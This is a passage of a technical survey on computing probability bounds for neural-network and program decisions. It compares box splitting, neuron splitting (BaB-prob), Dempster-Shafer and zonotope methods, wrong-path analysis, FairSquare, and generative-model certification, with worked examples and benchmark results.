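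Even the wide intervals may be enough to show that a probability is above or below a threshold. After one minute, ProbabilityBounds had shown for seven of the eight networks in the table that the probability of a violation is below 0.05. The regression tree had shown for all nine of its networks that the probability of a safe output is above 0.9. But if a program needs the crash probability to within 0.001, the undecided mass has to be small.

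Both methods depend on boxes, whose probability is easy to compute, but this makes them perform worse when many inputs matter. The fastest verifiers for yes-or-no questions about networks split on whether a hidden neuron is active instead of splitting the input space. Boetius and colleagues consider this promising for probabilities too, but point out that the resulting regions are not boxes and take a lot of computation to integrate over. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on neurons in this way.

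## Benchmarks of verifiers that do not rely on input boxes

The five-input braking car has a single flat decision boundary, but a grid with 32 cells per side leaves 3.1 million boxes undecided along it because boxes fit a slanted surface badly. A verifier can avoid this by dividing the input space along surfaces derived from the network.

### Splitting on a hidden neuron

A ReLU neuron either passes its input on (active) or returns 0 (inactive), and its crease is the set of inputs at which it switches between the two. *Property Inference For Neural Networks*, by Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, compares such a neuron to a conditional statement in an ordinary program, so that the pattern of active and inactive neurons captures the network's logic. Splitting on a neuron means analyzing the inputs that make it active separately from those that make it inactive, so that its ReLU is linear in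 each part.

A verifier needs to split only unstable neurons, which are those whose computed input bounds include both negative and positive numbers. The five-input car has none because its only ReLU is always active, so its score is a single linear expression.

For an example with a crease, suppose a car has two danger readings, uniform between 0 and 1, and brakes if the larger one is at least 0.7. A network can compute this with the score

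g(x) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − 0.7

The car brakes with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The second ReLU is always active, but the first is unstable and switches between active and inactive along the diagonal x1 = x2. The score is x1 − 0.7 where x1 ≥ x2, and x2 − 0.7 elsewhere. Each side of the diagonal contributes exactly 0.255 to the braking probability, so one split gives the exact answer. Interval arithmetic on a 32-by-32 grid leaves 90 boxes undecided, with a total probability of 0.088.

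Once a verifier has split on every unstable neuron, each cell is a polytope on which the score is linear. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) solves linear programs inside each polytope to answer yes-or-no questions about ACAS Xu. To compute a probability, the verifier must also integrate over each polytope.

### How BaB-prob works

Wang and Tsiotras extended neuron splitting to probabilities in *BaB-prob*. Their algorithm determines whether a score is positive with at least a given probability. It starts with one cell, the whole input region, and repeats these steps:

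1. It takes the cell with the widest gap between its probability bounds and splits it on an unstable neuron.
2. For each half, it computes linear lower and upper bounds on the score and on the input of every hidden neuron, using a method such as CROWN.
3. It turns these into bounds on the probability that an input lies in the half and has a positive score.
4. It adds up the bounds over all cells, and stops if the total lower bound reaches the required probability or the total upper bound falls below it.

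In step 3, the lower probability counts the inputs where the linear bounds prove that the score is positive and that every split neuron is on the required side. The upper probability counts the inputs where the bounds do not rule this out.

In the example with two readings, the input of the unstable neuron lies in [−1, 1]. CROWN bounds the ReLU below by 0 and above by (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, so the score lies between x2 − 0.7 and (x1 + x2)/2 − 0.2. The lower bound is at least 0 with probability 0.3 and the upper bound with probability 0.92, so the algorithm starts with [0.3, 0.92], while a box verifier starts with [0, 1]. A box verifier counts all the probability mass of a cell that the boundary crosses as undecided, whereas CROWN leaves undecided only the inputs where the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is at least 0. If the two bounds coincide, no input is undecided, even though the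 boundary crosses the cell.

The choice of neuron matters most in deep networks. Suppose the score above were the input of a ReLU in a second layer, and the algorithm split on this neuron first. For any input with x1 + x2 ≥ 0.4 and x2 < 0.7, the linear bounds would not show which half of the split it belongs to. These inputs have probability 0.62, which Wang and Tsiotras call the neuron's uncertainty level. In general, it is the probability that the lower linear bound on a neuron's input is negative while the upper bound is at least 0. After a split on x1 − x2, the second-layer neuron's uncertainty level falls to zero.

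They test two rules for choosing which neuron to split. The ordered rule always splits on an unstable neuron in the earliest possible layer, where the uncertainty level is zero because no approximation has entered yet. The scored rule ranks neurons by an estimate of how much a split would raise the lower bound on the score, then splits on the highest-ranked one whose uncertainty level is at most 0.01. A low uncertainty level does not guarantee a good split, because it limits only one source of the remaining gap, and a neuron in the first layer may have little effect on the score.

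The process ends because a network has finitely many neurons and each split fixes the state of one. When a cell has no unstable neurons left, its linear bounds are exact and its two probabilities are equal. Once every cell reaches this state, the total bounds coincide and the algorithm can answer. This argument needs no condition on ties. In the earlier example, where the score is 0 for half of all inputs, splitting into boxes always left a probability mass of 1/2 undecided, but one split on the neuron with the crease at 0.5 makes the two ReLU terms cancel.

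The number of cells is finite but can be very large. With k unstable neurons there are up to 2^k cells, though many of these cannot occur when there are few inputs. The creases of 50 neurons in a first layer divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions, a five-dimensional space into at most 2.4 million, and a space of 50 or more dimensions into as many as 2^50, so having many inputs is no advantage in itself. The method depends on most neurons being stable, or on the bounds being good enough long before every neuron is settled.

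### Results for 2 to 3,072 inputs

Wang and Tsiotras add Gaussian noise to an input and check whether there is a probability of at least 0.95 that the network's output meets a requirement, such as scoring the correct class above a given rival. They compare BaB-prob with the box verifier of Boetius and colleagues and with PROVEN, a 2019 method that computes linear bounds once and never splits. The table shows the share of problems solved within two minutes on benchmarks from VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers.

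| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | Boxes | BaB-prob, ordered rule | BaB-prob, scored rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 0% | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |
| linearizenn | 4 | 20.0% | 100% | 95.0% | 81.7% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| collins_rul | 400–800 | 91.9% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| relusplitter, MNIST | 784 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 100% | 96.3% |
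| cora | 784–3,072 | 19.4% | 17.2% | 58.9% | 34.4% |
| relusplitter, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 76.7% | 46.7% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| cifar100 | 3,072 | 49.0% | 7.0% | 52.0% | 57.0% |

Boxes did better on two of the three benchmarks with at most five inputs, and BaB-prob did better on all the larger ones. But splitting on neurons accounts for only part of BaB-prob's lead. On cifar100, PROVEN solved 49% of the problems without any splits, compared with 7% for boxes, so most of the improvement came from using the linear bounds to compute probabilities. On safenlp and the MNIST networks, most of it came from the splits.

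Among the networks that Wang and Tsiotras trained themselves, larger ones were harder to verify. On MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, both rules solved all 30 problems, while boxes solved a third. With ten layers of 1,024 neurons, the ordered rule solved 57%, the scored rule 20% and boxes 7%. On convolutional networks, which can have tens of thousands of neurons in a layer, the scored rule did better than the ordered rule and needed up to a hundred times fewer splits. It still solved only a third of the problems on the largest CIFAR-10 network, which had four convolutional layers.

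The comparison may understate how well boxes can perform, because both methods processed only four or eight cells at a time in most runs, and Boetius and colleagues designed their verifier for large batches. Larger batches would not help much with hundreds of relevant inputs, but they could help on safenlp, which has 30.

These results also concern an easier task than bounding a guard's probability in most generative programs. In the MNIST experiments, 99.7% of the noise lies within a distance of 0.02 of a fixed image, so many neurons probably never switch. Far more would switch in a program that draws a whole traffic scene at random. Solving a problem only requires showing whether the probability is above or below 0.95, so the success rates do not measure the undecided mass.

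### Sampled probabilities

The proofs for BaB-prob assume that the probability of each cell is exact. This probability is easy to compute for Gaussian inputs and a single linear condition, because a linear expression in Gaussian variables is Gaussian. Computing it takes much longer for cells with many conditions and many inputs. In their experiments, Wang and Tsiotras instead estimate each probability from 100,000 random samples, so the published intervals hold with a stated confidence and could be wrong.

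Their formula for the confidence that the true lower bound exceeds the required probability is

1 − exp(−N · ε² / (2V + 2ε/3))

Here N is the number of samples, ε is the distance between the estimated bound and the required probability, and V is the sum of p · (1 − p) over the cells, where p is each cell's lower probability. If a single cell gives an estimate of 0.96 and the requirement is 0.95, the chance of error is negligible. If the estimate is 0.951, the confidence is 66%. If the same 0.951 is spread over very many low-probability cells, the confidence drops to about 5%, because the errors in the estimates add up.

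The computed confidence exceeded 0.9999 in over 99.5% of the solved problems. This confidence is approximate because Wang and Tsiotras substitute estimates for the true probabilities in V, and because the formula does not account for the algorithm using the same samples to decide when to stop. They also truncate the Gaussian to its central 99.7%, so bounds for the full distribution would be up to 0.003 wider.

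A version with guaranteed results would need guaranteed bounds on the probability of each polytope. Covering the polytopes with boxes would provide these bounds, but would again require boxes along every slanted side. Computing the exact probability is #P-hard, so some problems must require either a very large number of cells or a very large amount of work per cell.

Two earlier tools also divide the inputs into regions with slanted sides. *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks* (Converse, Filieri and colleagues, 2020) presents SpaceScanner, which runs a network on concrete inputs, records the constraints that describe each response, and skips inputs whose response it has already recorded. Bounding the probability of each set of constraints gives sound intervals that narrow as the tool explores more responses. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled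 Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar as a set of points given by a center, a matrix of directions, linear constraints on how far to go in each direction, and a normal distribution over these distances. The probability of the set is the probability that the distances satisfy the constraints. A tool can pass such sets through a network exactly, but the published probabilities are estimates. *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) reports that the exact setting of the ProbStar tool gives 0.9769 for one ACAS Xu problem, outside the interval [0.9801, 0.9804] from its approximate setting.

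### Belief and plausibility

Neuron splitting changes the shape of the cells but still assumes that the input distribution is known. Dempster-Shafer structures relax this assumption. Each structure is a list of sets, called focal elements, each with a probability mass. The masses add up to 1. The sets may overlap, and the structure does not specify how each mass is distributed within its set.

Suppose all that a verifier knows about a score is this structure:

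| Focal element | Mass |
|---|---|
| [−0.5, −0.1] | 0.3 |
| [−0.2, 0.3] | 0.2 |
| [0.1, 0.6] | 0.5 |

The car brakes if the score is at least 0. The belief in an outcome is the total mass of the focal elements that lie entirely inside it, which is 0.5 for braking. The plausibility is the total mass of the focal elements that overlap it, which is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The true probability of braking lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

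Calculating such bounds for every threshold t gives a probability box, or p-box, a pair of functions that bound the probability that the score is at most t. The lower function adds up the masses of the intervals that end at or before t, and the upper function adds up those that begin at or before t. In the example, the probability of a score of at most 0.2 lies between 0.3 and 1, and that of a score of at most 0 lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) point out in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* that a p-box contains less information than the structure it comes from. The missing information doesn't affect the bounds for a guard that compares one score with zero, because they depend only on the p-box at t = 0.

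The bounds L and U of a box verifier are a belief and a plausibility. Each cell's computed score limits form a focal element, whose mass is the cell's probability. A cell adds to the belief in braking if its lower limit is at least 0, and to the plausibility if its upper limit is at least 0. The difference between plausibility and belief is the undecided mass. For the original braking car on the 4-by-4 grid, the belief is 6/16 and the plausibility is 13/16, so the undecided mass is 7/16. *Convergence Properties of an Interval Probabilistic Approach to System Reliability Estimation* (Joslyn and Kreinovich, 2004) makes a similar connection for engineering models, using random sampling to estimate both quantities.

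This also works for the crash probability if the focal elements include the number c that determines whether the car crashes. Dividing each undecided cell at c = 0.01 and c = 0.2 gives three parts. In the lowest part, the car crashes whether or not it brakes, so it adds to the belief. The middle part adds only to the plausibility, and the highest part adds to neither. The difference between plausibility and belief is 0.4375 · 0.19, the width calculated before.

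For a known input distribution, the theory gives the same bounds under different names. It becomes useful when the distribution is uncertain. Suppose a sensor reading is uniform on an interval of length 1, but an unknown bias shifts the start of the interval to somewhere between 0 and 0.1. The focal elements are then overlapping intervals, each at least 0.1 wide. The probability that the reading is at least 0.5 lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Refinement cannot narrow this range, because it comes from not knowing the sensor's bias.

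### From intervals to zonotopes

The direct way to use these structures is to compute one for each neuron, layer by layer. Goubault and Putot show that the resulting bounds can be very loose, using a network that computes ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2), where x1 is uniform between −2 and 2 and x2 is uniform between −1 and 1. The probability that the output is at least 2 is 0.25. With 1,000 intervals per input, the layer-by-layer method bounds this probability between 0.062 and 0.502.

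More intervals would hardly help. After the first layer, the method keeps the distribution of each neuron's output but not the dependence between the two outputs, so its bounds must hold for any dependence. For these two distributions, the limits under arbitrary dependence are 0.0625 and 0.5. A box verifier avoids this problem because it follows each cell through the whole network.

Goubault and Putot's better method does the same with zonotopes. A zonotope is a set of points described by linear expressions in variables that each range over [−1, 1]. As in CROWN, a term that occurs in two neurons can cancel. An unstable ReLU adds a new variable to cover the error. If its input z lies in [−1, 1], for example, its output becomes

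0.5 · z + 0.25 + 0.25 · e

where e is the new variable. The method divides each input into intervals, combines them into boxes, and multiplies the interval masses to get the mass of each box. It then passes each box through the network as a zonotope and adds up belief and plausibility at the end. On the two-input network, 1,000 intervals per input give [0.25, 0.251].

The method therefore still starts from boxes in a fixed grid, and the zonotopes only improve the score limits. For ACAS Xu, Goubault and Putot chose the grid by hand, with 80 and 50 intervals for the two angles and five or six for each of the other inputs, for 600,000 boxes in total. On nine networks with all five inputs random, the intervals for the probability of violating φ2 were 0.020 to 0.136 wide and took 40 to 52 seconds to compute. ProbStar's approximate setting gave similar widths in 140 to 505 seconds on a slightly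 stronger computer. On the eight networks that Li and colleagues also tested, the regression tree's intervals are 1.1 to 1.8 times narrower, but they took longer to compute, and the Gaussian inputs may not match exactly.

The order is reversed on the rocket lander, where Goubault and Putot report intervals 0.0006 to 0.034 wide after about 80 seconds, while Li and colleagues' regression tree left 0.079 to 0.65 of the mass undecided. The stopping rule probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues stopped splitting cells with a mass below 0.001, whereas Goubault and Putot's grid has about 1.8 million boxes with an average mass of 0.0000006. The number of boxes is uncertain because Goubault and Putot list 11 interval counts for a network with nine inputs. The input distributions may also differ.

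The zonotope method requires independent inputs because it multiplies their masses. Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, handle dependence with a copula, a function that describes the dependence between variables separately from their individual distributions. They update the copula at each layer, which recovers most of the precision lost by the layer-by-layer method. On the two-input network, their method gives [0.248, 0.252] but takes about twice as long as zonotopes. Intervals still lose precision with depth. Pifarré-Esquerda and colleagues go further by allowing both the masses and the copula to be uncertain, so the bounds hold for every input distribution that fits the available information.

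Even zonotopes overestimate the possible outputs at every unstable ReLU. To reduce this overestimation, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, run the network on samples that cover the input p-boxes, so they don't have to approximate the ReLUs. They prove that the results represent the output uncertainty accurately if the covering is dense enough, and they give error bounds.

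The sampled results alone are not certain bounds, because the network could behave differently between samples. A verifier can make them certain only by widening them by a proven error bound, which may be loose when the score can change quickly. Chwiałkowski and colleagues also compare samples with the zonotope bounds on ACAS Xu to measure, in part, how much of the bounds' width comes from conservatism.

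### When another representation beats boxes

With up to five inputs, boxes are usually the best choice for a guard with a known distribution, and zonotopes can tighten their score limits. BaB-prob did best on every benchmark with 30 inputs or more. Wang and Tsiotras tested no trained network with six to 29 inputs, so the number of inputs at which BaB-prob becomes the better choice is unknown.

The number of unstable neurons can matter more than the number of inputs. If a program adds slight camera noise to a known image, few neurons may be unstable, and splitting on them is feasible even with thousands of pixels. Splitting on 20 unstable neurons produces at most about a million cells. If the program draws the whole image at random, hundreds or thousands of neurons may be unstable, and neither boxes nor neuron splitting has been shown to work. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid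 have no creases, so the proof that BaB-prob terminates does not apply to them. Goubault and colleagues used copulas to analyze sigmoid networks, with three inputs and up to eight layers, that imitate the braking rules of a European train control system.

The difficulty of computing cell probabilities depends on the input distribution. Boxes suit independent inputs with known distributions, because the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its intervals. Cells with slanted sides suit correlated Gaussian inputs, as long as each cell has few conditions or the user accepts probabilities estimated by sampling. If the distribution is only partly known, a Dempster-Shafer structure or p-box can represent the uncertainty, while a box verifier that assigns an exact probability to each cell would give bounds that are too narrow.

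## Experiments on whole programs that end in a decision

The verifiers described so far start from a given input distribution and treat the network's score as exact. In a complete program, other code produces the inputs, and the computer rounds every intermediate result. Researchers have bounded probabilities for several kinds of complete programs, from small controllers to image generators that feed a classifier.

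### The wrong-path probability

A car's computer works with limited precision and noisy sensor readings, so its score differs slightly from the ideal one. If the ideal score is close to zero, the car may brake when the ideal program would continue, or vice versa. Lohar, Darulova and colleagues bound the probability of such a mistake, which they call the wrong-path probability, in *Discrete Choice in the Presence of Numerical Uncertainties* (2018).

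The analysis first computes e, a guaranteed limit on the difference between the ideal score and the computed one. If the program compares the score with a threshold t, the ideal and computed decisions can differ only when the ideal score lies in the critical interval [t − e, t + e]. The probability of this interval is therefore an upper bound on the wrong-path probability. The true value is usually lower, because an error must also move the score toward the threshold to change the decision. For example, if rounding raised every score by exactly e, only scores in the lower half of the interval would lead to the wrong branch.

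In the two-input braking example, the score x1 + x2 − 1 lies within e of zero with probability 1 − (1 − e)², which is 0.0199 for e = 0.01. Taking the wrong branch changes the risk of a crash by 0.19, so the crash probability of the real car is within 0.0199 · 0.19, or about 0.004, of the ideal value. A verifier can widen its bounds for the ideal program by this amount to cover the real one.

Lohar and colleagues use a controller with three inputs as their running example. The inputs are uniform between −15 and 15, and the controller raises an alarm if

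−x1·x2 − 2·x2·x3 − x1 − x3 ≤ 0

With 16-bit fixed-point numbers, e is about 0.204.

They first tried two existing methods on 17 small programs. One derives an exact symbolic formula for the probability and then evaluates it. It gave a number for all seven programs with one input, but for none of the ten with three to nine inputs. The other represents the input distributions with Dempster-Shafer structures and tracks linear dependencies between variables. It takes less than a second on the controller, but it returns a bound of 1 for that program and for eight of the others.

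### Ruling out cells

Most inputs never bring the score near the critical interval, so Lohar and colleagues added a way to discard them:

1. Divide the input space into a grid of at most 8,000 cells, with equally many pieces for each input.
2. For each cell, ask an SMT solver whether any input in it gives a score in the critical interval. (An SMT solver is a program that determines whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution.) If the answer is no, the cell contributes nothing. If the solver takes longer than a second, assume that the answer is yes.
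3. In each remaining cell, use the Dempster-Shafer analysis to bound the share of inputs whose score may fall in the critical interval. Multiply this share by the cell's mass and add up the results.

For the controller, the grid splits each input into 20 pieces, and the solver rules out 87% of the cells. The other 13% would give a bound of 0.13 on their own, but the analysis inside these cells lowers it to 0.0706. The whole computation takes 155 seconds. The bounds are not quite guaranteed, because one component solves linear programs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, but its rounding errors are many orders of magnitude smaller than the probabilities.

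Lohar and colleagues also tried a finer grid without the third step. A limit of 32,000 cells allows 31 pieces per input and gives a bound of 0.0799. Going from 20 to 31 pieces reduces the mass of the remaining cells from 0.13 to 0.08, roughly in proportion to cell width, as expected for a smooth boundary.

The true probability is much smaller than the bound. For a fixed x2, the controller's score is a sum of two independent uniform variables, so one can integrate its density by hand. When e is small, the score falls in the critical interval with probability about 0.0112 · e. For 16-bit numbers this gives 0.0023, a thirtieth of the bound. The results table lists the bound of 0.0706 under 32-bit floating-point numbers, whose rounding errors are much smaller than those of 16-bit numbers.

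### What the bound measures

The seven programs with one input show where the excess comes from, because their exact probabilities are known. The table gives results for uniform inputs and 32-bit floating-point errors.

| Program | Exact probability | Solver only, 32,000 cells | Cells left | Full method, 8,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sine | 0.00000076 | 0.0000313 | 1 | 0.0000645 |
| sineOrder3 | 0.0000019 | 0.0000625 | 2 | 0.0001230 |
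| sqroot | 0.0000087 | 0.0000313 | 1 | 0.0000938 |
| bspline0 | 0.0000105 | 0.0000313 | 1 | 0.0000606 |
| bspline1 | 0.0000025 | 0.0000625 | 2 | 0.0000195 |
| bspline2 | 0.0000022 | 0.0000625 | 2 | 0.0001719 |
| bspline3 | 0.0000015 | 0.0000313 | 1 | 0.0000078 |

Each of the 32,000 cells has a mass of 1/32,000, or 0.00003125. The solver rules out all but one or two cells, and the bound is the total mass of those that remain. The full method also analyzes the inside of the remaining cells but starts with larger cells, so its bounds are sometimes better and sometimes worse. No bound is off by more than 0.0002, and Lohar and colleagues describe the bounds as quite close to the exact results, but they are 5 to 85 times the exact values.

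An overestimate this large can reverse comparisons. For each program, Lohar and colleagues tested one threshold that the score is often near and one that it is rarely near. For bspline3, the exact probability is 0.0000015 at the first threshold and 0.00000028 at the second, while the bounds are 0.0000078 and 0.0000664. The bounds put the thresholds in the wrong order because they depend mostly on where the cell edges fall.

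The clearest evidence comes from changing the size of the error. In all seven one-input programs, 32-bit floating-point numbers reduce the exact probability by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with 16-bit fixed-point numbers. The bounds from the full method respond very differently depending on the number of inputs:

| Program | Inputs | 16-bit fixed-point | 32-bit floating-point | 32-bit, with input errors of 0.001 |
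|---|---|---|---|---|
| bspline2 | 1 | 0.00138 | 0.0000566 | 0.00608 |
| Alarm controller | 3 | 0.00635 | 0.00628 | 0.00632 |
| Iris classifier, first class | 4 | 0.0579 | 0.0570 | 0.0576 |
| Iris classifier, third class | 4 | 0.0950 | 0.0937 | 0.0944 |

The Iris classifier is linear and was trained to recognize three species of iris from four measurements of the flower. Its bound for the first class stays near 0.057 for all three error sizes. Lohar and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of their method.

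In the braking example, 94 cells of a 32-by-32 grid contain a score within 0.01 of zero, and together they have a mass of 0.092. If the error shrinks to 0.0001, the same 94 cells remain and the bound is still 0.092, although the true probability of the critical interval falls from 0.0199 to 0.0002. Once the error is small compared with the variation of the score over a cell, the bound is the mass of the cells that touch the decision boundary. With four inputs, 8,000 cells allow only nine pieces per input, so the Iris cells are far too wide for rounding errors to affect the bound. The figure of 0.057 is a valid upper limit on how often rounding changes the classifier's decision, but not an estimate of that frequency.

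The bound is tight when the error is large compared with the cells. For bspline2 with 16-bit numbers, the critical interval covers about ten cells, and the bound of 0.00138 is close to the exact value of 0.00132.

Better refinement would fix the results for the one-input programs. A uniform grid needs more than a million cells to get near the exact result for sine, but a verifier that splits only the undecided cell needs about 20 halvings. Lohar and colleagues suggest such splitting as a future improvement.

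A grid would help less with many inputs. Four of the programs are linear train controllers with three, five, seven and nine inputs. With up to 32,000 cells and no analysis inside them, the bounds are 0.048, 0.296, 0.537 and 0.855. They rise because the limit on cells allows fewer pieces per input as the number of inputs grows, and only three with nine inputs. For the largest controller, the Dempster-Shafer analysis gives a much better bound of 0.204 without any grid, because it tracks linear dependencies and a linear program has no others. Giving more pieces to the inputs that affect the score most reduced the full method's bounds by a third for the controllers with seven and nine inputs, but in most other programs it made little difference or made the bounds worse.

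The only neural network in the experiments imitates the logical AND with two hidden neurons, and Lohar and colleagues hold one of its two inputs constant. Its bound is 0.138, equivalent to about 1,100 of the 8,000 cells, although a one-input program should leave only a few cells undecided. The bound is probably this large because the network uses the exponential function, which the SMT solver cannot handle in general, so the solver may have failed to rule out many harmless cells.

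### A program that generates people

In these experiments, the input distributions are uniform or normal. In *FairSquare*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) use a separate population program to generate the inputs, which represent people. Their tool checks whether a decision program treats two groups of these people alike.

In the introductory example, the population program draws numbers for each person's ethnicity, college rank and years of work experience. About 16% of people belong to a minority, and the program adds 5 to their college rank, where a higher number means a worse college. The decision program does not take ethnicity as an input. It hires people whose college rank is at most 5 or whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5. The fairness requirement is that the hiring rate for the minority must be more than 0.9 times the rate for everyone else.

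The draws are normal, so one can check the answer by hand. The program hires about 9% of the minority and 18.6% of the others, a ratio of 0.48. If the decision program multiplies experience by 5, college rank matters less and the ratio rises to about 0.95. FairSquare proves that the first version violates the requirement and the second satisfies it.

FairSquare combines the two programs into one logical formula that describes which random draws lead to a given outcome, such as a minority applicant getting the job. It then has to bound the probability of the region that the formula defines. The methods described earlier choose a cell and then try to decide it. FairSquare instead uses an SMT solver to find a box that lies entirely inside the region.

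In the braking example, a box with x1 in [l1, u1] and x2 in [l2, u2] lies on the braking side if l1 + l2 ≥ 1. The solver can search directly for four numbers that satisfy this condition. FairSquare adds the mass of the box to the lower bound, then searches for another box that does not overlap it. The same search outside the region gives the upper bound. The undecided mass is the mass of the part of the input space that no box covers yet.

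Freely chosen boxes can cover the space efficiently. On the braking side, the largest box is the quarter of the square where both inputs exceed 0.5. This leaves two triangles, and the largest box in each again covers half the area. In the best case, 30 boxes leave a mass of 0.0625 uncovered. Splitting undecided cells into four takes 229 computations of score limits to reach about the same undecided mass.

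The solver does not take probability mass into account when it chooses boxes, so it might keep returning tiny ones. Albarghouthi and colleagues use two techniques to prevent this. They approximate each probability density by a function with five steps and first ask for boxes in which every side covers a large share of the probability. When the solver finds none, they lower the requirement. They also extend each box as far as possible, one side at a time. With neither technique, the tool's bounds on the hiring ratio for a classifier with four variables were still outside the range from 0.01 to 4 after 30 rounds.

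The bounds provably converge to the exact probability. The solver handles the formula exactly, so it adds no approximation error, but it may take a very long time to finish.

To test FairSquare, Albarghouthi and colleagues trained decision trees, linear classifiers and small neural networks to predict high incomes from US census data. They combined 13 decision programs with three population programs, one with independent variables and two with correlated ones. A combination counted as fair if women received the prediction "high income" at more than 0.85 times the rate for men. Within 15 minutes per problem, FairSquare proved 21 of the 39 combinations fair and 11 unfair.

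The population program strongly affected the results. None of the decision trees uses a person's sex, and all are fair if the variables are independent. With correlated variables, three of the four original trees are unfair. One of them becomes fair for every population when it changes 15% of its "low income" decisions for women to "high income", and its accuracy falls only from 79% to 76%.

The seven unsolved problems involve programs with more variables. For a linear classifier with six variables and the simplest population, the tool made 634 calls to the solver and only narrowed the ratio to between 0.02 and 35.3. If both groups' rates have similar bounds, an upper limit of 35 means that each rate's upper bound was about 35 times its lower bound, even though the decision boundary is a single flat surface. In three of the other unsolved cases, the tool did not finish preparing the formula.

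The solver is also slow on each box. For a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron, one problem took 466 calls and 456 seconds, or about a second per call. Boetius and colleagues replaced these calls with fast splitting and bound propagation, and their verifier takes less than a minute to solve problems that FairSquare cannot solve in 15 minutes.

FairSquare's approach also has difficulty with programs that have many paths. Albarghouthi and colleagues compared it with the older path-by-path tool of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues. On three of the older tool's own test programs, which have thousands of paths, FairSquare had not completed the formula after two hours, while the older tool bounded various probabilities for each program within that time. FairSquare did better on the 13 problems that used one of the correlated populations, solving 11 while the older tool solved three.

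### Following a line through an image generator

Nobody can write a population program for photographs by hand, but a learned generator can take its place. The generator is a neural network that turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into an image. The whole program draws a latent vector z, computes the image g(z) and passes it to a classifier. The latent vector typically has 30 to 100 entries, far fewer than the image has pixels, and its distribution is simple. A verifier can therefore partition the space of latent vectors (the latent space) and analyze the generator and classifier as one large network.

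*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) does this for a single line in the latent space. An encoder converts two photographs, such as a face and its mirror image, into latent vectors, and the generator turns the points between these vectors into pictures of the head at intermediate angles. The paper's tool, ApproxLine, bounds the probability that a classifier still detects an attribute such as baldness in the picture generated from a uniformly random point on the line. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version called GenProve.

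A ReLU network is linear between the points where some neuron switches, so it turns a line segment into a chain of segments. The tool works layer by layer, cutting each segment wherever a neuron switches and dividing its probability among the pieces in proportion to their length. After the last layer, it cuts the segments at the decision boundary and adds up the probability on each side. These totals are exact, and no segment stays undecided.

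However, the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers. ApproxLine reduces computation by replacing short neighboring segments with one box that contains them all. It keeps the segments' total probability but not how that probability is distributed within the box, and it uses interval arithmetic to propagate the box through the remaining layers.

Mirman and colleagues illustrate this with a chain in two dimensions. After a ReLU layer, the chain runs through the points (1, 2), (0, 2.5), (0, 3), (0, 3.5), (0, 4), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). The last segment has probability 0.4, and the first five have a total probability of 0.6. The tool replaces these five with the box [0, 1] × [2, 4.5].

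Whether merging segments into a box loses precision depends on what the classifier does next. Suppose its score is the second value minus the first. The score is at least 1 everywhere in the box, so the box's entire probability of 0.6 counts as positive. On the last segment, the score falls from 3.5 to −1.5 and is positive for 70% of the length. The lower and upper bounds both equal the exact answer, 0.88. If the classifier subtracts a further 2, scores in the box range from −1 to 2.5, so the box is undecided. The bounds become [0.12, 0.72], while following all the segments would give 0.653. The undecided mass is the probability of the merged boxes that the decision boundary may cross.

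Few such boxes were left in the experiments. Mirman and colleagues used a generator with about 74,000 neurons and a classifier with about 25,000, both trained on photographs of celebrities. The classifier detects 40 attributes. For 100 pairs of photographs, the intervals were less than 0.002 wide on average, and each pair took under 30 seconds. The exact version often ran out of memory on these networks. In another test, they added a mustache to a face by moving through the latent space. They proved that 30 of the 40 attributes never change during this move, and that the classifier's answer on "no beard" stays correct with a probability between 0.83522 and 0.83528.

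They also tried zonotopes but could not prove anything with them. A convex set that contains both ends of the path must also contain their pixel-by-pixel average, a meaningless image of two overlaid faces. But they seem to have enclosed the entire path in a single zonotope. Cutting the line into many short pieces first would reduce this problem, and splitting is most efficient when there is only one input variable. The comparison therefore does not show that following segments is better than bound propagation combined with splitting.

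The main limitation is that the bounds apply to a random point on the line between two chosen photographs in latent space, not to a random face. The generators in these experiments have 32 or 64 latent variables, and a line in such a space has probability zero under the generator's own distribution. Any finite number of lines also has probability zero, so verifying more of them does not help. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) also certifies changes along chosen directions in the latent space, such as those that alter one feature of an image.

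### Boxes in the latent space

To bound the probability for a randomly generated image, a verifier needs cells with positive probability. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues (2020) write the generator and the classifier as a single probabilistic program and analyze it on boxes in the latent space. Each ReLU becomes a conditional. If interval arithmetic cannot determine which branch is taken, their algorithm, PROLIP, follows both and encloses the results in one box.

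PROLIP bounds the classifier's sensitivity instead of the probability of a class. The property concerns two randomly generated images. If they are close together, the classifier's outputs for them should, with high probability, differ by at most k times the distance between the images. For a given box of latent vectors, PROLIP computes three things:

- a box that contains all images the generator can produce from these vectors, which also limits how far apart two of them can be
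- an upper bound on the classifier's sensitivity for images in that box
- the probability that two independent latent vectors both fall into the box, which is the square of the box's mass

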